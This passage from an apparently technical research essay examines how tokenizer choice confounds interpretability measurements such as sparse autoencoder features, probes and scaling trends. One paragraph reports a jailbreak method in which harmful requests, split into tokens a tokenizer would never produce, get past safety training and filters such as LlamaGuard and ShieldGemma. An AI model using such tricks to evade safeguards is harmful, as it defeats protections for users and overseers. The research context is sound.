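Benchmark scores from these models already show a learning effect, because they are calculated per question, not per token. Lopardo and colleagues tested the TokSuite models in five languages. The gap between the best and worst model averaged 4.5 percentage points per language and reached 46 points on one benchmark. Larger vocabularies may explain part of the gap because they add parameters, but three models with about 256,000 entries each are spread across the ranking. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Text Compression* that the choice of tokenizer hardly mattered for English tasks but made a consistent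 difference in multilingual ones. Comparing internal measurements on English alone could therefore miss most of the learning effect.

Even in a controlled collection, a correlation with one property of a tokenizer can be due to another property. Meister found that models whose tokenizers split more of the names in program code tended to have worse bits per byte on ordinary multilingual text, with a correlation of 0.57. Among the 19 tokenizers that use plain byte-pair encoding, the correlation was only 0.17. The tokenization algorithm affects both quantities, which probably explains most of the original correlation. Anyone who correlates L0 or probe accuracy with bytes per token across such models should repeat the calculation separately for each algorithm.

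### The missing experiment with sparse autoencoders

Meister, Altıntaş and colleagues, and Lopardo and colleagues all study their models' predictions or answers, not their activations. A limited literature search found no study that trains sparse autoencoders on these collections. The comparison of mT5 and ByT5 described earlier uses probes, but those two models differ in more than their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dang and colleagues as finding that ByT5 needs more layers than mT5 to encode the grammatical structure of words. Researchers who probe both models at the same fixed layer could therefore wrongly conclude that ByT5 doesn't encode this structure, when it does so in a later layer.

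Another collection suits the experiment with autoencoders better. Lopardo and colleagues trained VISTA, a set of models with 130 or 350 million parameters, to study vocabulary size on its own. The larger English models come with vocabularies of 8,192, 32,768, 65,536 and 98,304 entries. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Take the four larger English models that use byte-pair encoding.
2. Choose one layer, one type of autoencoder and one dictionary size for all four.
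3. Train the autoencoders on the same documents, weighting each token by its bytes.
4. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds per model.
5. Run everything on the same held-out text, and calculate each measurement per token, per byte and on spans aligned across all four models.
6. Compare the variation between tokenizers with the variation between seeds.

The type of autoencoder has to stay the same because it can affect the results more than the model does. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features and measured how much worse the model predicted the token. The results differed more between types of autoencoder than between models of different sizes with the same type. To study L0, researchers would also need a type that doesn't set L0 in advance, such as JumpReLU.

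Repeated seeds are necessary because the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds, so finding the same overlap between models with different vocabularies would not be evidence of a tokenizer effect. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones did.

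The language models also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that benchmark scores across Meister's tokenizers spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated training runs. A careful version of the experiment would therefore train at least one of the four models twice.

The tokenizer may affect the features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on the 212,000 most common sequences of one to six tokens, and most responded to at least one of them. If most features track common token sequences, a different vocabulary should produce different features. The experiment would show whether the features still differ when researchers describe them by the words they respond to instead of by tokens.

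Suppose the average activation frequency of a group of features varied by 20 percent across the four models when counted per token, but by 3 percent on aligned spans, with 3 percent variation between seeds. Nearly all of the difference would then come from how activations are counted. If the models instead varied by 12 percent on aligned spans, the tokenizer would have changed what they learned, but the experiment couldn't show whether the cause was the longer tokens, the extra parameters or the amount of text in each training sequence.

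### Changing the segmentation for one model

Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and change only how they split the text. Tokenizer B keeps "Berlin" whole, but its vocabulary probably also contains " Ber" and "lin". Running model B once with the single token and once with those two tokens isolates the effect of the split at inference, because both runs use the same trained model.

A cautious procedure changes only a little of the text:

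1. Find words that tokenizer B keeps whole and tokenizer A splits, where B's vocabulary also contains A's pieces.
2. Split a random 1 percent of these words the way A does, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run model B on the original and the altered token sequences.
4. Compare the measurement at the end of each split word and at the words that follow.
5. Compare the loss on the following words too, as a sign of how unusual the input is for the model.

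The earlier feature that is active on every token of "Berlin" has a frequency of 0.144 percent in model B. If researchers split all 300 occurrences and the feature responds to both pieces, it is active on 600 of 208,633 tokens, or 0.288 percent. If it responds only to "lin", the frequency stays at 0.144 percent. In both cases, it is active on 300 words. The experiment therefore shows how much the choice of unit reduces a measurement's sensitivity to segmentation.

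Models can handle unusual segmentations to some extent, but their behaviour changes. Geh and colleagues (2025), cited by Altıntaş and colleagues, found that segmenting a harmful request in a way the tokenizer never would can get it past a model's safety training while keeping its meaning intact. The method also worked against separate filters such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. A probe for harmful requests might fail on such input for the same reason, even though the model still interprets the request correctly.

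The main difficulty is that a token boundary carries information about the text. Like the token " wor" in Hayase and colleagues' example, " Ber" would be evidence to model B that the word is not "Berlin". Model B's activation at " Ber" would therefore represent the start of some other word, whereas model A's is still compatible with "Berlin". So a change in model B's measurements after re-segmentation combines the effects of having more tokens and of unfamiliar input, and can't be used to predict what model B would have learned with tokenizer A.

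A small rise in loss on the following words would make the result more convincing but not conclusive, since a model can predict well even when its activations are unusual. It would be better to test a model trained on varied segmentations. BPE dropout produces these by randomly skipping merges during training, and Altıntaş and colleagues mention it as a way to make models more robust.

Typing errors are a poor substitute for re-segmentation because they also change the text. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" makes Llama 3.2's tokenizer produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Across the 14 models, this kind of noise lowered accuracy by 21 percent on average in languages other than English. Accuracy still fell by 18 percent for the model that reads single bytes, although its tokenizer has no words to break into odd fragments. Most of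 the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the altered text rather than the altered tokens.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

As the section on bytes explained, learning can't cause a difference that already exists between untrained versions of two models. To compare internal measurements of untrained models, researchers need several sets of random weights for each, because one set could give an unusual result.

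Two TokSuite models at their starting weights would make a good untrained pair, because their layers are identical and so are the vectors of all the tokens their vocabularies share. A gap between them would come from the segmentation and from the tokens that only one vocabulary has.

Untrained networks still contain information about words, because each token has its own random vector. A probe on an untrained model B could learn that the vector for " Berlin" means "city". In an untrained model A, the last piece of both "Berlin" and "Dublin" is "lin", so the probe would have to rely on whatever the random attention weights carry over from the earlier piece. The untrained baseline measures how much this difference helps the probe on model B.

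Subtracting the baseline is harder to justify than measuring it. Suppose the probes score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 60% | 65% |
| Accuracy after training | 90% | 92% |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | 27 |
| Share of errors removed | 75% | 77% |

Training raised model A's accuracy by more percentage points, but it removed a larger share of model B's errors. Both calculations are valid, so researchers should report each model's accuracy before and after training, which lets readers see that the gap shrank from five points to two.

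Karvonen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained autoencoders on the final version of Pythia-1B and on a version with random weights. The trained model's autoencoders generally got significantly higher scores on the tests in *SAEBench*. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether separate groups of features represent separate concepts. It trains a probe for each of several classes, switches off the features most relevant to one class, and calculates how much more that class's probe suffers than the others:

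score = (average change in accuracy for the targeted class) − (average change for the other classes)

The probes on the random model start at a substantially lower accuracy, which limits how far they can fall. Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing this score across models may mislead, and say they designed most of their tests to compare different autoencoders on the same model. The warning also applies to two trained models with different tokenizers. If model A's probes start at 80 percent and model B's at 95, equal falls in accuracy don't mean the two autoencoders separate concepts equally well.

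Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks to check their count of neurons that behave alike in two models. Across three random seeds, they found few matches, and the number didn't grow systematically with model size. The trend they found in trained models therefore doesn't come from the matching procedure or from larger models having more neurons to choose from.

Neurons in two untrained models could match because both respond to the same common token, but the result indicates that this happens too rarely to produce many matches. Training might still create such neurons. Recognising a common token is often useful to a model, so two trained models could share more token detectors if their vocabularies overlap more. Comparing untrained models can't test this, because they have learned nothing from their tokenizers.

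### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary, so it shows what a model does when no tokenizer has grouped the text in advance. Every token covers one byte, so per-token and per-byte averages are the same.

*Byte Language Models* compares models that read bytes with models that use a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In one experiment, a byte-level model with a billion parameters copied a string of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and several of the bytes that followed attended to the same position. The model apparently collects information about a stretch of text at one position, much as a token does in an ordinary model.

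A second experiment tested whether the collected information is enough for later layers. The procedure used a smaller byte-level model's predictions to divide the text into short spans. In a chosen range of layers, it replaced the activations in each span with their average, which shortened the sequence about fourfold. After those layers, it returned the results to the individual byte positions. Without retraining, the byte-level model kept nearly all of its performance on several tasks when the procedure covered layers 21 to 27, a quarter of its 28 layers. The same procedure badly reduced the performance of the model with ordinary tokens at almost every choice of layers.

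This is good evidence that the byte-level model can work with groups of bytes, but weaker evidence that it learned the groups without help. For the first 30 percent of training, its recipe averaged the vectors of four consecutive bytes and had the model predict the next four as a group, much as the later test averages about four bytes at a time. The byte-level model also has extra vectors for short sequences of bytes, which act somewhat like a vocabulary. The ordinary model had neither this training nor the extra vectors. If the test shortened both models' sequences fourfold, it also merged about four tokens at a time in the ordinary model, which is much more text than four bytes.

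A byte-level model is therefore not a neutral standard for other models. Suppose it gathers information about "Berlin" at the "n". A probe would do better there than at the "B", and an average over all seven bytes of " Berlin" would mix positions with different roles. Comparing the byte-level model with model A at the ends of A's tokens would avoid some of this if both models finish processing a word at the same place.

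The losses in *Byte Language Models* show how much of an apparent difference between models can come from the unit over which losses are averaged. The byte-level model has a loss below 0.1 bits on 57 percent of the bytes, while the ordinary model averages less than 0.1 bits per byte on tokens that make up only 16 percent of the text. Averaging over token spans, as described earlier, makes the two distributions nearly match. Without that step, one might conclude that very different parts of a text are hard to predict for each model.

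The comparison also depends on what researchers hold equal. The byte-level models have lower bits per byte than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but higher bits per byte for the same amount of training computation, because they process several times as many positions. Autoencoder or probe results could likewise be better for one kind of model at equal size and for the other at equal training computation. TokSuite's byte-level model allows a better-controlled comparison because it has the same training recipe as the other 13 models, though it was trained on the least text.

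### Trends over model size

Tokenizers cause less trouble when researchers want to know how a measurement changes with model size within one family. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so on a given text they all have the same number of bytes per token. Suppose a measurement per byte follows a power law, c × N^α, where N is the model's size. The measurement per token is then b times as large, where b is the number of bytes per token, and taking logarithms gives

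log(measurement per token) = log(b × c) + α × log N

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. The tokenizer changes its height, log(b × c), but not its slope, α. Changing from tokenizer A to tokenizer B raises the line by log(4.8 / 4.0). Dravid and colleagues therefore treat the exponent α as the main result of their fits and expect the constant c to depend more on the model families.

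Pooling data from two model families can create a trend that neither family has. In the next example, the measurement is 10 units per byte for every model. The three smaller models come from a family that uses tokenizer A, and the three larger ones from a family that uses tokenizer B.

| Parameters, in billions | Tokenizer | Units per byte | Units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 40 |
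| 2 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | A | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | B | 10 | 48 |
| 16 | B | 10 | 48 |
| 32 | B | 10 | 48 |

The slope is zero within each family. A single line fitted to all six per-token values has a slope of 0.068, so the measurement seems to grow by nearly 5 percent each time the model doubles in size. This false slope is small compared with the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 in the study of matching neurons, but it could account for all of a weak trend.

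Fitting one shared slope and a separate intercept for each family removes the problem, which has the same source as the pooled correlation between bits per byte and unigram-normalized loss discussed earlier. Separate intercepts work even if we don't know whether bytes, words or spans are the right unit, because they absorb any constant factor. They also absorb real differences in level between the families, so we can use the fit to compare trends but not the families' levels.

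A constant factor is a strong assumption, however. Suppose a measurement rises from 40 to 80 as a model becomes ten times larger, a slope of 0.30. If another tokenizer adds 20 to both values instead of multiplying them, they become 60 and 100, and the slope falls to 0.22. The learning effect could also shrink or grow with model size. TokSuite checked this kind of change in behaviour using Llama 3.2's tokenizer. Models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26, 26 and 22 percent of their accuracy on altered questions, so size made little difference. Lotz and colleagues found that small models can predict which tokenizers will matter significantly in larger ones. Neither result concerns activations, so researchers would have to check separately whether a gap in an internal measurement stays constant across model sizes.

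Vocabulary size can also distort plots of a measurement against total parameter count. TokSuite's 14 models have identical layers, but their total parameter counts differ by a factor of almost 1.8, so such a plot would make differences in vocabulary look like differences in model size. Counting only parameters outside the vocabulary avoids this, as does counting neurons, which Dravid and colleagues do.

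Comparing only two models cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the tokenizer. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their tests gave quite different patterns for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and suggested that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well. That is plausible, but the two models also have different tokenizers, architectures and training data. Testing several sizes of Pythia would show whether size alone produces the change.

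### What to report

A paper that compares internal measurements across tokenizers should give readers enough to recalculate the results in another unit:

- The text, including its languages and the share of program code, and any parts left out because alignment failed.
- The size of the text in bytes.
- The number of tokens each model makes of it, with and without special tokens.
- Each model's vocabulary size, and its number of parameters with and without the vocabulary.
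- The length of the windows in bytes as well as tokens. The main reconstruction scores in *SAEBench* use windows of 128 tokens, which would hold 512 bytes for model A and about 614 for model B.
- The weighting, meaning whether each token, byte, word, span or document counts equally.
- The baseline, such as zero or mean ablation, a probe on shuffled labels or an untrained network, with its own score for each model.
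- The results under at least two normalizations, such as the share of tokens and the byte-weighted share.
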